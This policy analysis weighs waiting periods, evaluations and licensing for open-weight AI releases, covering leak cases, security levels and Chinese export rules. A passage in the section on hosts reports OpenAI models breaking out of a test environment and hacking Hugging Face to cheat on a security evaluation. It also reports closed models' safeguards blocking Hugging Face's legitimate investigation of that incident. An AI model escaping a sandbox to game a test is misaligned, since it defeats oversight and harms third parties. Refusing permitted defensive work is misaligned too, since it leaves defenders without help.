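Both sides argue about the burden on small developers, but published figures are scarce. Mishcon de Reya thinks a rich frontier lab could bear the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team, but gives no estimate. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a filing takes 105 hours, which is the FTC's estimate for its longer merger form. At $100 an hour, it would cost $10,500. Suppose an outside worst-case test costs $500,000, a little less than CAISI could spend per model family on its present budget.

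| Releaser | Training cost (invented) | Filing, $10,500 | Outside test, $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University fine-tuning a model | $1,000 | 10.5 times the training cost | 500 times |
| Start-up fine-tuning a model | $100,000 | About a tenth | 5 times |
| Large company training a base model | $100 million | About 0.01% | 0.5% |

The large company would barely notice either expense, but the university would give up on the release or upload the model anonymously. If every derivative required a filing, that alone would stop most academic fine-tuning, so the threshold for which derivatives must file matters more than the length of the form.

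Neither SB 1047 nor the European rule would impose these costs on the university or the start-up. Under SB 1047, only developers of covered models would have needed an annual outside audit and a compliance statement signed by a senior executive. Under the European rule, a modifier who crosses the one-third threshold normally has to document only the modification, but one who modifies a systemic-risk model to that extent takes on the full duties to assess and reduce its risks. Under the broad reading of the FRONTIER Act, both the university and the start-up could have to file.

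### Exempting small developers

Smaller developers complained in 2026 about being left out as well as overburdened. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller and open-source labs feared the White House's voluntary framework would entrench closed models that carry the government's approval. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Exempting these companies from a duty would not address their complaint about being left out unless they could also volunteer for the review.

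Critics complain that large labs support mandatory testing because their smaller rivals cannot afford it. Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's proposed exemption for smaller developers the right structure, but does not want AI labs to set the capability threshold alone.

Other exemptions depend on the developer's revenue or the terms of release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to a successor to SB 1047 so that the bill would not overburden start-ups. The EU excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Models lose the exemption if the developer charges for access or restricts commercial use, and systemic-risk models do not qualify.

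Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding who pays for an annual audit, but not which models need testing, because a start-up with no revenue can download a $100 million model and inherit nearly all its abilities. Most small releasers need not pay for that testing themselves. If the base model has already met the mandate's requirements, someone who makes a modest change to it should have to do nothing more, or at most file a notice. If it hasn't, CAISI could test the base model once at public expense, which would cost far less than having everyone who builds on it test it separately.

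## Leaks, theft and equivalent models from abroad

Waiting periods, staged releases and consultation windows all depend on a capability staying out of general circulation until the developer publishes the weights. But someone with authorized access can leak the weights, an intruder can steal them, or a developer outside the rule's reach can publish an equally capable model. The effective delay is the part of the required wait that passes before any of these puts the capability into general circulation.

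### Two leaks and a break-in

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers it approved case by case. Early in March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, and that someone asked Meta to add a link to them in its code repository. Meta said it shared such models so that researchers could help evaluate them.

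People who ignored Meta's terms could use the leaked LLaMA model immediately, which left those who respected the terms worse off. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, but according to *Runaway LLaMA* they held back the weights of their version, Alpaca, while they discussed the matter with Meta.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company often releases models without fanfare. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 for a few customers. It carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak but did not prevent it. Despite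 its age and compression, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users, according to The Decoder.

An incident in April 2026 was less serious because nobody reported that the weights had been taken. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how an unauthorised group gained access to the model, reportedly by guessing where it was located. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to AllSides' 2026 article of the same title. The group had been using Mythos since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Because the group had access only to a hosted model, Anthropic could still cut it off.

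The Mistral leak came from a partner, and the LLaMA leak apparently came from someone with approved access. Any mandate that requires developers to share weights before release would carry the same risk. Each additional recipient also makes the source of a leak harder to identify, as PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak* notes. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's machines, and defenders could use a hosted version. If some partners need the full weights, the developer can watermark each copy differently.

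### Security levels

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the most widely used scale for rating protection against theft. It covers 38 ways of attacking model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Security level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
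|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their highest-priority operations |

Little public evidence shows which security levels developers meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate because the labs' levels are not public. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the top level, appeared only in 2026, so no developer can have a long record of meeting it.

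SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, would be excessive for most models under a release mandate, because a thief gains only a short head start on a scheduled release. A state would probably keep the theft quiet, so one dangerous actor would have the model but the delay would still hold back everyone else. A public leak, such as one on 4chan, would end the delay for everyone. SL3, which covers insiders and criminal gangs, is therefore a better minimum. A model that its developer may never publish needs stronger protection.

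Even SL3 would be a new burden for some open-weight developers. A university that now publishes its weights as soon as training ends would first have to guard them for months.

### How long the delay lasts

Suppose the capability escapes at a constant rate h per month, counting leaks, theft and equivalent models together. For small values, h is roughly the chance of escape in any one month. The chance that the capability is still contained after t months is e^(−ht). Adding this up over a required wait of T months gives:

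expected effective delay = (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h

Nobody has measured h, so the rates in the table are illustrative.

| Required wait | Expected delay, h = 0.05 | Chance of early escape, h = 0.05 | Expected delay, h = 0.3 | Chance of early escape, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 14% | 2.0 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 26% | 2.8 months | 83% |
| 12 months | 9.0 months | 45% | 3.2 months | 97% |

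At the lower rate, a six-month wait produces an expected delay of most of six months. At the higher rate, extending the wait from six months to twelve adds only about two weeks of expected delay, yet people who obey the law may have to wait the full extra six months for that model. However long the wait, the expected delay cannot exceed 1/h, which is 20 months at the lower rate and 3.3 months at the higher.

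If the three risks are independent, their rates add up. Suppose leaks and theft together contribute 0.05 per month and foreign rivals contribute 0.25. A six-month wait would then produce an expected delay of 2.8 months. Perfect security would raise that only to 3.1 months, while getting the rivals to wait too, with security unchanged, would raise it to 5.2.

Adding partners also shortens the expected delay. If each outside organisation that holds the weights adds 0.005 to the monthly rate, ten of them add 0.05 and sixty add 0.3. With sixty holders, the expected delay from a six-month wait would be at most 2.8 months, even if nobody stole the weights and no rival existed.

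The rate would not be constant, because the risk of a leak jumps when a new group receives the weights and the risk from rivals rises as they catch up. A formula based on the average rate therefore probably overstates the risk for short waits and understates it for long ones.

### Rivals outside the rule

An American or European mandate cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights at home. A law can apply to any model offered within its territory, as the EU's AI Act does, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets there.

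An American order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Within days, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could run on their own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The timing of Z.ai's release was probably a coincidence, since the company must have been preparing it for months. GLM-5.2 was not equivalent to the best closed American models, because it was weaker at hacking. The order kept the most advanced skills restricted, but customers who lost access soon had alternatives.

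A mandate that covers only American developers achieves most when their open models lead. They did not lead in early December 2026, when, by Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind the closed frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 90-day wait for Ergo alone would have delayed access to general capability by close to zero days, because Kimi had already surpassed it. The wait might still have mattered if Ergo were unusually good at something dangerous.

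Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's answers. Anthropic says that this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Uren notes that the researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks its impact is overstated. If distillation does matter, a waiting period that begins with closed deployment is weaker than it looks, because rivals can distil the hosted model while its weights are still private.

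Protecting the weights does not protect the methods used to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a competitor can pick up some of this knowledge from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Enforcement through hosts and cloud providers

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer may still be able to regulate the companies that distribute or run its model, such as Hugging Face and Amazon. MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail their safety assessments relies on this power. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that controls can work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints.

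Critics reply that such restrictions would affect only law-abiding users. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar point about banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, saying that legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. The Stanford team's caution over Alpaca fits this pattern.

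MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun control, and that governments still outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images. Digital contraband is a closer comparison than guns because people can copy it for almost nothing. But keeping any abuse image out of circulation prevents some harm, whereas a model that can help someone start a pandemic has to reach only one competent attacker. Pressure on hosts is therefore better at reducing common misuse by amateurs than at preventing a rare catastrophe.

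Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, which few people can run at home. Muse Spark Open, for example, has 816 billion weights. But a customer can rent computers abroad, or compress the model so that it needs fewer of them. An American cloud company would also have to find out what its customers are running. The Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to report some foreign customers who trained large models, but the rule never took effect.

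War on the Rocks urges Congress to start extending software liability to the distribution of AI models. It leaves open whether sites such as Hugging Face should have to run basic integrity checks, and how sites and developers should divide liability. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous. It would rather match how a model is released to the risk it poses, which is close to the purpose of a staged release.

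Removing foreign models from American sites would also hurt defenders. Uren reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a security evaluation. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish it from an attack. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

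A legislature could give hosts a narrower duty not to list a covered model, wherever it came from, until the waiting period had passed. For a Chinese model already available on Chinese sites, this would mostly delay Americans who use the usual channels. The duty is easier to justify for a model whose evaluation found a specific danger than for every foreign release.

### China's registration rule

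China is also beginning to control exports of its models. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register transfers of these technologies from that day until the final list takes effect. It exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

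China's draft export catalogue would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). That is about twice the size of Mistral's Large 4. Future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies could essentially export as soon as they reported. Such a licence works more like a duty to notify, because it has no waiting period and the ministry described no safety test.

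A Chinese developer could still let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface without an export licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but the terms would be easier if the developer used its own overseas cloud.

The draft is less clear about models with dangerous skills. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws. A general-purpose model may be able to do both, and the public explanation leaves unclear how officials would classify it. GLM-5.3 should be exempt because its weights came out in August, before the proposal. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted in October that anyone could download them while the rules were pending. Officials might treat a more capable successor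 differently. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what the government classes as core data, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

So far registration seems to be quick. On 22 October, six days after the notice, an account affiliated with state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But officials now learn of planned releases through the system, which could make it easier to stop one. If Beijing began to hold back China's strongest models, an American waiting period would become much more effective. Uren predicted in July that the flow of highly capable open models was ending, though Moonshot and Z.ai both published major models within the next five weeks.

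### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Anthropic argues that safety testing must be global to be effective, and that China might agree because it too would suffer from AI-enabled biological attacks. MacCarthy also thinks cooperation is feasible if it is narrow and technical, and notes that the US and Chinese governments already work together against online scam centres.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, due to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which closely match except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

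On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, shortly before the leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen on 18–19 November.

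Sharing test methods would make it easier to compare American and Chinese evaluations but would not make developers delay releases. To prevent a rival's release from cutting a mandated delay short, both countries would need to require similar delays for models above a similar capability level. They could easily check that a developer had waited, but would find it harder to check that the developer had tested its model properly.

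Agreeing on the level of capability might be even harder, because the United States keeps its own hacking benchmarks classified. An agreement between the United States and China also would not bind Mistral in France, or a city government in Brazil that fine-tunes a model already in circulation.

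## How much of licensing's benefit the weaker duties keep, and what they cost

Leaks and foreign releases reduce the value of any rule about publishing weights, including a licence. A legislature choosing a weaker duty needs to know how much of the remaining protection it would give up. A licence provides information about the model, time to prepare, a veto, conditions on the release, and a company to hold accountable. The table rates each duty against a licence that provides all five in full.

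| Duty | Information | Time | Veto | Conditions | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Little | Full | None | None | Little |
| Third-party evaluation | Most | Little | None | None | Some |
| Staged release | Some | Most | None | Some | Little |
| Consultation window | Some | Some | None | Little | Little |
| Self-certification | Some | None | None | Some | Most |

An outside evaluator who has the weights can learn nearly everything a licensing authority could. Staged release shows how people use the model, but those lessons are in time only if they come before the first public download. Officials in a consultation window learn about the dangers they choose to test for, which under the current US order means hacking. A self-certifying developer reports its own tests and has a reason not to test too thoroughly. A waiting period reveals only the faults that happen to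 appear in closed use.

A waiting period delays release for as long as the legislature specifies, and staged release delays full release by the combined length of its stages. The American version of a consultation window lasts about a month. An evaluation takes some weeks. Self-certification adds no delay because the developer can publish on the day it signs.

By definition, none of the duties includes a veto. Staged release limits who can use the model until the last step, and a certification standard can require precautions such as filtering the training data. Partners in a consultation window may accept limits on early use, but those limits end when the model is published. An evaluator can only recommend changes, and a waiting period only sets the earliest release date.

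Self-certification improves accountability the most, because the developer owes a fine if its statement was false. An evaluation produces a report that victims could use in court against a developer who ignored it. Under a waiting period or staged release, the developer is accountable only for releasing too early. A consultation window may even make it less clear who is responsible, because the developer can point out that officials saw the model and did not object.

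A law that combined evaluation, a waiting period and a certificate would provide most of the information, time and accountability that licensing does. The main difference would be that regulators could not veto a release.

### What the veto is worth

A simple model helps show when the veto matters. Let s be the share of dangerous models that testing catches, v the chance that a developer withholds a model after a bad result when no law requires it to, and d the share of a published model's harm that the delay prevents.

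A licence that also imposes the delay stops every dangerous model the tests catch. The ones they miss still have to wait, so the share of harm it averts is:

licence = s + (1 − s)d

If the law requires only evaluation and a wait, some developers publish after a bad result, and the delay then prevents just part of the harm:

evaluation and wait = s(v + (1 − v)d) + (1 − s)d

The values in the table are illustrative. In every row, testing catches 70% of dangerous models.

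| v | d | Harm averted by a licence | Harm averted by evaluation and a wait | Share of the licence's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 79% | 59% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 73% | 48% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 79% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 23% | 31% |

In this example, the developer's willingness to hold back (v) matters more than the length of the wait, but it is also hard to estimate. OpenAI and Meta both concluded that their open models had passed, so we can learn little from their releases about what either would do after a failure. The closest case is Z.ai, which found GLM-5.3 unexpectedly good at hacking and published it two weeks later.

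The veto adds more when tests are better, because an authority with poor tests rarely has grounds to refuse a release. With the first row's values for v and d, the weaker duties would keep 84% of the licence's benefit if testing caught 30% of dangerous models, but 73% if it caught 90%.

The model leaves out several things that would change the comparison:

- It assumes that a refused model does no harm, although a rival may publish an equivalent. This exaggerates the licence's advantage.
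- It uses the same d whether or not the tests caught the danger. A warning should make the wait more useful, because defenders know what to repair. If d were 0.5 for models that the tests caught and 0.3 for the rest, the share kept in the first row would rise from 75% to 82%.
- It ignores false alarms. In the earlier invented example, 57 of the 66 models that a worst-case test flagged were harmless. An authority that refused every flagged model would keep all 57 from the public, whereas a release mandate would let their developers publish after the wait.
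- It covers only developers who obey the law. If half of all dangerous models came from elsewhere, the percentages in the last column would stay the same, but both systems would avert half as much harm.

The value of d should also reflect the effective delay, after leaks and equivalent releases, not the number of days in the statute.

### What users lose during a delay

The best available estimate of what open models save their users comes from Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to many AI models. Open models there cost about 84% less than closed ones, yet closed models handled 80% of the traffic. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had already saved users between $350 million and $1.23 billion, and that customers worldwide would have saved another $24.8 billion in 2025 by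 switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and signed the industry letter defending open weights.

The smaller figure better estimates the cost of a delay, because a delay takes away only what people would have used. At 2025 levels, losing every open model for 90 days would have cost users roughly $90 million to $300 million. A waiting period would cost less over the same 90 days, because users would keep the models already published and miss only the improvement in the newest ones. But an own-model clock would repeat that loss with every release, leaving users permanently three months behind.

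These figures are probably far too low for 2026. Taboga (2026) estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 7.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in January to 58 trillion in July. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% to 23%. Traffic to all other models, many of them open, grew almost sixteenfold. Nagle and Yue also excluded fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own hardware, the uses that most need downloadable weights.

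Customers at the cheaper end of the market would notice a delay most. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models' scores on a difficult science test with the cost of running the test. Open models gave the best results at low and middle prices, and closed models gave the best results at the highest prices.

Part of the saving comes from competition between many companies that host the same weights. During an own-model wait, nobody can host the model without the developer's permission. Taboga describes how Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after launch, which let other companies serve the model. If it had been required to wait 90 days, customers could have depended on Moonshot's servers for that whole period.

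### Research, defence and compliance

A 90-day delay postpones most research projects without preventing them, because researchers can keep working on older models in the meantime. A long delay or a ban would do more damage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions could slow safety research and push investment and talent into more permissive countries, but it expected narrowly targeted restrictions to do less harm.

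A delay also withholds useful tools from defenders, unless the law gives security teams early access. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a security benchmark, and open-weight models had the highest scores under both of its limits on how long a model could work. Kimi K3 came first under the standard limit, though its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the margin of error. With more time, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash came first in a run that cost $2.

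Compliance costs fall hardest on small releasers, and exemptions can spare most of them. Larger developers can afford the tests but might decide that publishing is no longer worthwhile. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who publish anyway are counting on longer-term gains, and some might stop if they faced a new expense. A waiting period might instead make a commercial developer that profits from exclusive hosting more willing to publish.

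### Do closed developers gain?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules its competitors can't afford to follow. He says a testing agency would create long queues of models awaiting approval, and calls it a "DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers. Dario Amodei replies that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies and less capable models.

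Only a handful of companies publish leading open-weight models, so a rule that discouraged two of them would considerably reduce customers' choice. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sides with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, but a city with that many restaurants can lose a few without diners noticing.

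Share prices offer some evidence of who competes with whom. Taboga compared closing prices on 15 and 17 July, around the launch of Kimi K3. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35%, and MiniMax, another Chinese open-weight developer, fell 17%. Futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5% and 1.8%, respectively. Taboga suggests that the big American companies are better protected because customers also buy their software, support and contractual guarantees, which open weights don't replace.

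If so, delaying an open model might help other open-weight developers more than it helps Anthropic. But the evidence is weak, because company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came in the same days. Customers do leave closed models when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Closed developers would therefore gain something from delays to open rivals, but nobody has shown how much.

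### The industry letter

The July 2026 letter defending open weights began with 25 companies (Fortune, 2026) and had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). According to Axios, the launch of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

The signatories argue that open weights spread AI to more businesses, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They also say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but the letter does not mention waiting periods and contains no estimate of the harm a short delay would do.

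The signatories' position on testing is less clear. They want rigorous evaluation, but they also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm that has already happened, the government could act only after the weights had been released. If a dangerous test result counts, the signatories could support evaluation before release. Several probably would. OpenAI, which signed alongside NVIDIA, had asked Congress in June to make government evaluation compulsory.

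### Lambert's forecast of a ban

Open-weight developers also fear that a short delay will become an indefinite one. In *6 months to live for open models* (12 July 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that the US government would most likely ban or "indefinitely delay" any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected such a model within six months. He also thought that the capability level at which the government claimed a right to review models would rise far more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively.

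So far the forecast has not come true. On 4 August the White House exempted American open models from its voluntary reviews, as Ramkumar (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon have published weights since Lambert wrote. The US government did not stop the release of Kimi K3, which clearly beat GLM-5.2 in the British and American governments' hacking tests.

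In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found no broad commercial ban by mid-October either. Congress was considering narrower limits on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and also cover models fine-tuned, merged or distilled from Chinese ones. Neither would prevent anyone from publishing weights, but Zhou expects that companies with government customers may rely less on Chinese models.

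Lambert had suggested two ways to avoid a ban, and both soon happened. The first was a coalition, and the industry letter appeared 12 days later. The second was a capable American open model, which would make it harder to treat openness as a Chinese problem, and Meta published Muse Spark Open in October. By early December, Lambert was "cautiously very optimistic" about American open models in a podcast about Amazon's Ergo (radio.dk). The political pressure has eased, but the forecast period has another month left, and officials have said they may extend reviews to open models.

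### The case that the weaker duties are enough

Mishcon de Reya argues that keeping weights closed may gain time but doesn't change the long-term outcome, because other developers catch up and determined states get what they want anyway. If that is right, refusing a licence amounts to imposing a longer delay. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months and the law already requires a three-month wait, the power to refuse adds only three months of protection. It also exposes every developer to the risk that an official will refuse a harmless model.

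Existing tests can't prove a model safe, so a licensing official would often have to decide on inconclusive evidence. Under a mandate, the public still gets the test results and defenders still get a warning. These are persuasive reasons to stop short of a licence for most models, which are neither far ahead of their rivals nor unusually dangerous.

This argument is much less persuasive for a model that is the first to offer a dangerous skill. If no equivalent model is coming soon, a veto could keep that skill out of circulation for years. That delay could matter a great deal in biology, where defences take years to build.

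### The case that they are licensing under another name

Others besides the Center for American Progress see a licensing system behind the government's voluntary reviews. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

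Officials who can delay a product's release can also ask its maker for favours. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use its leverage over AI companies to restrict speech. With open weights, officials would apply most of this pressure before publication, because they would have little leverage over the model afterwards.

Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorised. But a company would have to sue, and it may lose months of sales while it waits for a ruling. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation that would bind this and future administrations. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model, including an open-weight one.

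The critics are largely right about the current arrangement. Their objection would be weaker against a statute with published criteria, a fixed deadline, and a right to publish after that deadline that officials could not override on their own.

### The case that they are too weak to matter

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government has stopped too soon. It points out that the executive order creates a benchmark for identifying dangerous models, which a compulsory system would need, but rules out using it in such a system. A release mandate would make testing against the benchmark compulsory, but a developer could still ignore the result.

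The model's averages also hide differences between developers. A v of 0.6 could describe an industry in which half the developers always hold back a model that fails and the other half do so only 20% of the time. With d at 0.3, the weaker duties keep all of the licence's benefit for the careful half and 50% for the rest, an average of 75%. But careful developers would probably have tested their models anyway, so the law is mainly for the rest, and for them the weaker duties lose half of the licence's benefit.

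Congress could recover much of the lost benefit by letting officials ask a court to stop a release in an emergency. Suppose courts blocked half of the releases that developers would otherwise make after a bad test result. In the most pessimistic row of the table, the chance that a flagged model stayed private would rise from 20% to 60%, and the share of licensing's benefit kept from 31% to 65%. Judges would have to be willing to act on a test result before anyone had been harmed.
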